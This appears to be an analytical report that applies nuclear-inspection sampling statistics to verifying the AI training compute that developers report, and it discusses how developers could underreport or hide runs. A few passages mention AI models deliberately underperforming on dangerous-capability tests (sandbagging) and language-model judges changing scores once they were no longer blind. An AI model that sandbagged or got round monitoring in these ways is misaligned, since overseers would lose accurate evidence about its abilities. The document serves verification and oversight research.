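In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the chips ran at half that speed, the training used about 10²³ FLOP.

The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6·P·D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

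Developers may use any method if they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, but they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. With a 30% margin, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 11.7 × 10²⁴, so the model may be above the threshold even if the developer is honest. An honest report rules this out only if it is below about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

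The guidelines do not attach a probability to the 30%. If the true value falls within that range 95% of the time, the standard deviation is about 15%. That is much larger than the 1% the IAEA expects of a plutonium reprocessing plant, but smaller than the 25% it expects of separate waste storage.

Much of the error is likely to be systematic. If a developer assumes that its chips ran at 40% of peak speed when they actually ran at 50%, its estimate will be 20% too low for the whole run, however many chips it used.

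### What counts as training

The total also depends on which operations the developer includes. The guidelines for the EU threshold count compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of any larger model whose outputs it used to teach the new one.

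A developer that wants to report a lower training total can describe part of the training as exploratory research, just as a plant operator can write off material as waste. The total number of chip-hours would still be correct, so an inspector would have to check what the chips were doing.

Experts also disagree about what should count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue for treating generating training data as separate from training, because a developer can store the data and use it for several models. Two honest developers could therefore report quite different totals for the same work unless they follow the same rules.

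### Checking a declared training run

Erben and colleagues distinguish between developers that underreport compute and developers that do not report a training run at all. To detect underreporting, they suggest that the regulator ask for two estimates, one based on hardware and one based on the number of parameters, and compare them. The developer declares the inputs to both formulas, and the regulator checks whether they are consistent.

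Honest estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues give more than tenfold as an example of an implausible discrepancy. A developer that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report half that amount in one estimate, falling below the EU threshold, and the gap between its two estimates would still be within the range for honest reporting. A careful cheat would also change the inputs so that both estimates came out low. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing figures from the same developer cannot detect fraudulent reporting.

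The regulator could add a third estimate based on electricity use. For example, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At half that speed, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kW, the run uses about 7.9 million kilowatt-hours. This estimate helps only if the meter reading comes from someone other than the developer, such as the electricity supplier, and even then the meter also records all other electricity use at the site.

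Cloud companies could provide a more direct check. Many developers rent their chips from these companies, whose bills record how many chips each customer had and for how long. The regulator could compare these records with the developer's declaration, or check only a sample of jobs. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data, but they would have to develop reliable ways to tell training from other work.

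Without that distinction, the bills give only an upper limit. A developer that rents 20,000 H100 chips for 100 days can perform up to 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at half the peak speed. If it declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and says it used the remaining time for experiments and serving customers, an inspector cannot disprove this from the bills alone.

The developer and the cloud company may also belong to the same corporate group, and a developer could split a run among several cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would often need help from other governments. Because of these problems, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for data to prove their own compliance.

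A regulator could also estimate compute from a model's performance, since models trained with more compute tend to do better. This requires no confidential records, but the estimate is rough because training methods keep improving. The method would also cast suspicion on some honest developers. When a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the guidelines allow its developer to leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the model may perform better than its declared compute suggests.

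### Finding runs that nobody declared

A sampling plan covers only the items on the list, so an inspector also needs a way to find training runs missing from it. Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large groups of chips, using company announcements, chip makers' sales records and, as a last resort, satellite images.

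A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters with a peak capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster a tenth of that size, running at half its peak speed, could reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in almost eight months. A map limited to the largest clusters would therefore miss many places where training above the EU threshold could happen.

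Employees may know about a run that appears in no outside record. EU rules on whistleblowers already apply to breaches of the AI Act, and the California and Illinois laws protect certain employees who report violations.

### Lessons from nuclear inspection

Inspecting AI developers in several countries would require an international agreement. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked at how nuclear treaties solved similar problems. The strongest inspection system for each type of treaty had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though undetected violations would not appear in this record. Earlier safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

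Baker considers rules on training AI with thousands of specialised chips. States might have to declare where their data centres are, and inspectors would visit to check that monitoring mechanisms built into the chips were present and working. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of these inspections would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear safeguards. Nuclear inspections are evidence that states can accept intrusive visits, but not that the chip mechanisms would work. Baker argues that developing these mechanisms, and starting with a limited inspection system that states could later expand, would make the remaining problems manageable.

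Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Like finished fuel assemblies, they can be counted, so a company's records should match its stock exactly. Chip makers' sales records could provide an independent check on the company's reported purchases. But a complete count shows only how much computing the company could have done.

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally store a record of the weights it is working on, so that inspectors could find out what the chips did. The developer would declare its training runs and keep enough information to show how each one produced its weights. Inspectors would then read the records of a sample of the chips and check whether the declared runs account for them. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could train on unmonitored chips.

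Shavit's scheme most closely resembles the inspection of drums in a store, because the inspector compares a sample of independent records with the operator's declaration. But in 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the necessary technology was not yet available and that full implementation would need a worldwide effort by governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers.

### Test scores and incidents

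Evaluation scores are easier to verify than compute because an authority with access to the model can repeat the test. If a model answers 80% of questions of a certain kind correctly, its score on 500 new questions of that kind has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

The larger problem is that the developer controls the model as well as the reported score. A developer can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging), or submit a different version for testing from the one it sells. An inspector who repeated the test would then get the same misleading score. Results also depend on how testers phrase their questions, and the Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first.

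Incident counts are the hardest to verify. An authority can investigate a reported incident, but it has no list of unreported ones to sample. The developer also has to judge whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. The states accept incident reports from the public, which could reveal some omissions, but the public is unlikely to know about an incident inside a company. California will begin publishing annual summaries by January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but they will be anonymised, so outsiders may be unable to tell which developer left out an incident.

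### Six quantities compared

The inspection models in the earlier sections need a list of separate items, an independent measurement with a known error, and some assurance that the list is complete. The table applies these requirements to six quantities that developers report or an inspector could ask for.

| Quantity | Is it a sum of separate items? | Is there an independent measurement, and with what error? | Can the developer leave items out? |
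|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Yes, of operations on each chip or in each phase of training | Only indirect estimates. The two standard methods can differ by a factor of two, and cloud bills give an upper limit | Yes, by describing training as research or splitting it among cloud companies |
| Chip inventory | Yes, one item per chip | Inspectors could count chips, with almost no error at sites they can visit, and compare the count with sales records | Yes, by keeping chips at an undeclared site |
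| Chip-hours per job | Yes, the hours each chip spends on the job | Cloud bills are accurate about time but not about its purpose. If the developer owns the chips, there is no outside record yet | Yes, by mislabelling a job or running it on undeclared chips |
| Energy use | Yes, one reading per meter and period | The electricity supplier's meter is usually accurate within about 1% for a whole site, but converting energy into compute adds much larger errors | Hard at a metered site, but possible with private generators or an undeclared site |
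| Evaluation scores | An average over separate test questions | An authority can repeat the test. With 500 questions, the standard deviation is about two percentage points, plus an unknown error if the model underperforms on purpose | Yes, by not reporting some tests |
| Incident counts | Yes, one item per incident | No complete one. Reports from employees and the public cover an unknown share | Yes, and the remaining records may show no gap |

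## Applying the inspection models to reported AI figures

A developer's list of computing jobs is the closest AI equivalent to a plant's list of drums. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 1,000 jobs of 10²³ operations each, for a total of 10²⁶. The American state laws apply only above that total, so they would not cover the model. If the developer actually used 20% more operations than it declared, the goal quantity M is 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

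The inspector draws 25 jobs at random and estimates the compute used in each, for example from chip-hours and electricity readings. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 20% of the job's declared size. All the estimates also share a systematic error with a standard deviation of 15%, which follows from the European Commission's 30% margin if that margin holds 95% of the time. The inspector accepts a false alarm probability α of 5%. These figures are invented, but they are enough to show which parts of the inspection matter most.

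### A small excess in every job

If the developer spreads the excess evenly, each job used 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The best test against this plan is the sum test. Scaled up to all 1,000 jobs, the sum of the differences has a standard deviation of

1,000 × 10²³ × √(0.2²/25 + 0.15²) = 1.55 × 10²⁵

The detection probability is therefore Φ(2/1.55 − 1.645), or 36%. The table shows how it changes with the number of jobs and the size of the shared error.

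| Jobs re-measured | Shared error 15% | Shared error 7.5% | No shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| 25 | 36% | 76% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 84% | almost 100% |

With a shared error of 15%, re-measuring every job instead of 25 adds only two percentage points, while halving the shared error and still re-measuring 25 jobs adds 40. The inspector could halve the shared error by using four independent measurement methods, like the four scales in the drum store.

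Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an error of this kind on Nvidia A100 chips. Random noise in a power meter averages out over time, but the meter can't show how much energy the chips spent on each operation. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. Re-running the declared work under known conditions lowered this bound to 0.34, and further assumptions about the hidden work lowered it to 0.059. If the declared jobs in the example filled half the capacity, the hidden 20% would equal 0.1 times capacity, and only the lowest bound would rule it out. Kimpson and colleagues add that re-running helps only if the inspector knows the chips' clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish.

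### A large excess in a few jobs

The developer can instead report most jobs correctly and hide the whole excess in a few. If it spreads the excess over 20 jobs, each used eleven times its declared compute, and the inspector will notice any that appear in the sample. The sample of 25 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

| Jobs that contain the excess | True size of each, compared with its declared size | Chance that 25 checks include one | Checks for a 90% chance |
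|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 times | 2.5% | 900 |
| 5 | 41 times | 12% | 369 |
| 20 | 11 times | 40% | 109 |
| 100 | 3 times | 93% | 23 |
| 200 | 2 times | over 99% | 11 |

An operator can hide at most 2 kg of plutonium in the record of a 2 kg drum, but there is no such limit on how much computation a developer can hide in the record of one job. The developer could report one enormous job as an ordinary one, and 25 checks would almost certainly miss it.

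The inspector therefore needs a rough upper limit on the size of every job before sampling, which cloud bills could provide. If the bills show that no job can have used more than twice its declared compute, the developer has to falsify at least 200 records, and a sample of 25 will almost certainly include some of them. Combining a crude check of all 1,000 jobs with a careful check of 25 works much better than careful checks alone, as combining instruments did for the drum store.

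Recent proposals for checking AI systems use the same sampling formula. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying that a claimed training run took place, re-runs randomly chosen segments of the run. If 10% of the segments are fabricated, checking 29 gives at least a 95% chance of detecting the fraud. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a client who checks 10 of the 1,000 blocks in a company's computation has a 65% chance of finding tampering that affects 100 of them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider security devices built into AI chips, where testing one finished device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

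These probabilities depend heavily on how much the cheat has to alter. If only 2% of the segments were fabricated, the same share as in the plan with 20 jobs, 29 draws would find a fabricated segment only 44% of the time. A developer that hides compute can choose the share it fabricates, so an inspector should not assume 10%.

### Jobs missing from the record

The developer's safest plan is to leave the extra work off the list. Suppose it runs 1,200 jobs of 10²³ operations each and declares 1,000 of them accurately. Every listed figure is true, so the alarm probability is 5%, the same as for an honest developer, even if the inspector re-measures all 1,000 jobs. If an alarm did occur, an investigation that looked only at the listed jobs would clear the developer.

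To find the missing jobs, the inspector has to compare the list with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version of this method, called "compute accounting", which aims to show that too little unverified compute remains for a violation. Suppose the developer's known chips could have performed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations during the period. The declared jobs account for 10²⁶, which leaves 3 × 10²⁵, more than enough for the hidden work. The inspector can rule out a violation only by showing that over a third of this remainder was idle or went to permitted uses.

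The remainder resembles a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF), and a developer can manipulate it in a similar way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers may inflate the compute they report for declared work, for instance by claiming more runs of a job than they made. This makes the remainder look smaller and can hide undeclared jobs. An inspector who uses compute accounting therefore has to look for jobs that are smaller than declared as well as larger. If the sum test in the example has to detect both at the same 5% false alarm probability, its detection probability falls from 36% to 25%.

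This kind of accounting covers only chips the inspector knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of AI agreements into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first as violations require less compute. They cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

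According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips if nobody tries to conceal them. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete the hidden work in the example in 47 days. The developer could therefore do this work at a site near the detection limit, or at a smaller one if it had more time.

### What the developer would have to lose

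A 36% chance of detection can still deter. Let the gain from undetected cheating be 1 and the cost of a false alarm 0.1. By the condition for honesty, the loss if caught must then exceed

(0.64 + 0.1 × 0.05)/0.36 ≈ 1.8

times the gain. If the developer hides everything in five jobs, the detection probability is 12% and the loss has to exceed 7.4 times the gain. If it leaves the jobs off the list and the investigation never looks beyond the list, no penalty is high enough.

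To compare this with a real penalty, suppose that hiding the compute is worth $100 million to the developer, perhaps because it avoids delays and disclosures that would help competitors. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps fines, which depend on severity, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The violation here would be failing to publish the documents the law requires of large developers above the threshold, since the law does not require developers to report their compute. A 2026 amendment reduced these caps from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

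The table shows the detection probability needed if the fine were the developer's only loss and false alarms cost nothing.

| Fine | Detection probability needed to deter a gain of $100 million |
|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation) | 99.0% |
| $3 million (later violation) | 97.1% |
| $10 million (first violation before the amendment) | 90.9% |
| $30 million (later violation before the amendment) | 76.9% |

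None of these fines would be enough with a 36% chance of detection. At that probability, a fine of $1 million deters only if the gain is below about $560,000. The hidden compute alone would cost far more, about $22 million for 11 million H100 hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour. By contrast, the EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, which would deter a gain of €100 million at a detection probability of just over 14%.

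A developer caught lying would probably lose more than the fine. It might lose customers, government contracts, investors or staff, and regulators might check everything it reported afterwards. If the chance of detection is 36%, the fine and these other losses must total about $179 million to deter a developer from lying for a gain of $100 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose more than that if its revenue fell by 1% for a year. In the tax experiment in the Dominican Republic, firms responded strongly to the threat of public naming, which suggests that some companies take such losses seriously.

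But nobody knows how customers would react to a false compute figure. They might not care, especially if the hidden compute gave them a better model. New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so it adds no damages to the state's fine. A regulator that counts on reputational losses should at least make its findings public.

### How published models of AI verification compare

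In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) solves a game in which two rival countries agree to pause AI development and either may secretly continue. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if the other country detects the cheating in time and resumes its own development. Gan finds that a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating.

The condition for honesty gives the same answer. The gain from undetected cheating is 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and the loss if caught is 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), so the detection probability has to exceed 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The penalty here is the rival's return to the race rather than a fine. This threat deters cheating only if the rival would prefer racing to waiting, and in some of Gan's calculations the rival would not, because racing is too dangerous.

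Gan also points out that a country that cheated at this detection level would succeed 68% of the time. An inspector who wanted to prevent a catastrophe and did not trust the payoffs would want far better detection, but the parties might refuse it. With Gan's figures for the start of the pause, the most intensive monitoring that both countries would accept detects cheating only 49% of the time.

Detection gets harder as the pause goes on because computing power continues to grow, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The time available to detect it falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, and inspectors have to work faster to achieve the same detection probability. After 18.9 months in the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to survive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules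 out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

The game has no false alarms, and its monitoring cost does not include the security risk of letting a rival look inside. Both omissions make agreement look easier. Aarne and Petrie also analyse when AI agreements would be stable. They find that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, but they list the restriction to binary actions as a limitation. A model in which a country either complies or cheats cannot show how the choice between many small falsifications and a few large ones affects detection.

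*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies an inspection game to companies that handle personal data. An auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. Checking ten controls instead of eight would raise the chance in one audit to 40%, and so would noticing every deficiency in the eight. The book concludes that auditors should become better at noticing deficiencies or choose controls more carefully rather than check more of them, but the choice between better noticing and more checking depends on their costs.

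The calculation for three audits also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the problem. This would be a serious mistake in the compute example. Three independent audits with a 36% chance each would have a combined detection probability of 74%, but if the inspector uses the same method each time, the systematic error stays the same and the combined probability remains below 38%.

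*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) also finds the penalty paradox in a game between an AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it. As in nuclear inspection, committing to an audit rule in advance can avoid the paradox.

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies such a commitment for companies that run AI models for others and put up a deposit they lose if caught cheating. With the deposit size in the paper's example, no constant audit rate deters cheating, but auditing a company more often when its behaviour looks suspicious does. An honest company's suspicion score fades over time, so it ends up facing only the basic audit rate. This approach needs a useful signal of suspicion, which an inspector would not have for jobs missing from the record.

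### Priorities for an inspection plan

The example suggests that an inspector should spend money first on checking that the record is complete, because neither better instruments nor larger samples can find an undeclared job on a site that nobody inspects. The undeclared nuclear sites in Baker's history illustrate this risk.

The next priority is to reduce the shared error. Independent methods are valuable for this even if each is no more accurate than the existing one. A larger sample is worthwhile only after that, unless the inspector fears a few very large falsifications and has no other way to limit their size.

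The inspector should announce how many jobs it will check and what will trigger an alarm, but keep the choice of jobs secret until the developer has submitted its records. *SciCheck* follows this rule by using random numbers that the developer cannot predict. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends keeping the client's verification strategy secret too. This secrecy may catch a careless cheat, but it gives up the advantage of inspector leadership, because a developer can't be deterred by a rule it doesn't know. The detection probabilities in the example hold even if the developer knows everything except which jobs will be drawn.

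The model should also include the cost of false alarms. Suppose an alarm lets inspectors examine the developer's code and model weights, and the resulting risk to trade secrets costs an honest developer $50 million. If the false-alarm probability α is 5%, each inspection costs that developer $2.5 million on average, or $30 million a year with monthly inspections. This cost barely affects deterrence, but it gives honest developers a strong reason to oppose the system. Lowering α to 1% would cut the cost by four fifths, but it would also cut the detection probability from 36% to 15%.

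A better solution is to make the first response to an alarm less intrusive. Suppose the inspector sets α at 20% for the initial test, and an alarm leads only to another set of measurements with a different method. If the new method is equally accurate and its errors are independent, the inspector can set its α at 25% and examine the code only if both tests raise an alarm. The probability of examining an honest developer's code is still 5%, but the detection probability rises to 49%. When the developer is honest, the inspector needs the additional measurements only one time in five.

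False alarms matter more when monitoring is continuous. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached an external sensor to one chip and compared its electric current with recordings of permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but at this rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on the recordings of permitted work. If they omit some of that work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, and if the operator has corrupted them, it may miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

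Protecting trade secrets can weaken an inspection. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor who sees only statistics with random noise added to protect privacy. The developer responds to the gaps in what the auditor can see, so the choice of where to add noise becomes part of the game.

### Where the model does not fit

The sum test does not suit evaluation scores, because it assumes that the reported figures add up to a total and that cheating changes this total. Suppose a developer runs a test of 500 new questions ten times and reports only the best score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, the best will be about 2.8 points above the model's true average. The reported score is real, so re-marking that test would find nothing wrong. The problem is again one of completeness, because the developer has concealed the other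 nine results.

Sampling can still help with scores and other claims if the rules prevent this kind of selection. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a lottery to decide which safety claims an independent party must reproduce, so that a laboratory cannot avoid verification by labelling its strongest claims as lower-tier. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that evaluators commit to their scores blind and reveal them afterwards. In its pilot study, language-model judges changed some scores once they were no longer blind. The D test gives the probability of detecting a falsification of a given size, but neither of these methods does.

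A developer near a legal threshold has to hide only enough computation to get below it. If its true total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations and it reports 0.99 × 10²⁶, it hides 6 × 10²⁴, and the inspector in the example would detect this only about 10% of the time. Many reports just below the threshold would be suspicious, as they were in Gujarat, but a developer can lawfully plan a training run to stay below it.

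The inspector could respond by checking such reports more often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies audit plans in which the probability of an audit depends on what an agent reports. In an adaptive version, the probability also depends on the distribution of all agents' reports, so a cluster below a threshold could automatically lead to more checks there. Developers that had honestly planned to stay below the threshold would then face more of the false alarms.

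It is also unclear what M should be. The significant quantity at least reflects how much material a bomb needs, but no comparable amount of hidden compute marks the point at which a violation becomes dangerous. The choice matters a great deal for the 25 checks in the example:

| Hidden compute, as a share of the declared total | Detection probability if spread over all jobs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
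| 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |

M would also change over time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so an inspection plan designed to detect 50% might soon have to detect 20%.

Finally, the model assumes that each job has a true size on which both sides could agree. If a developer and an inspector honestly disagree about whether 10% of the compute counts as training, the difference looks to the inspector exactly like a 10% falsification. The honest developer then faces an alarm 16% of the time instead of 5%, and re-measuring more jobs would make an alarm more likely. The two sides can prevent this by defining training compute more clearly before inspections begin.
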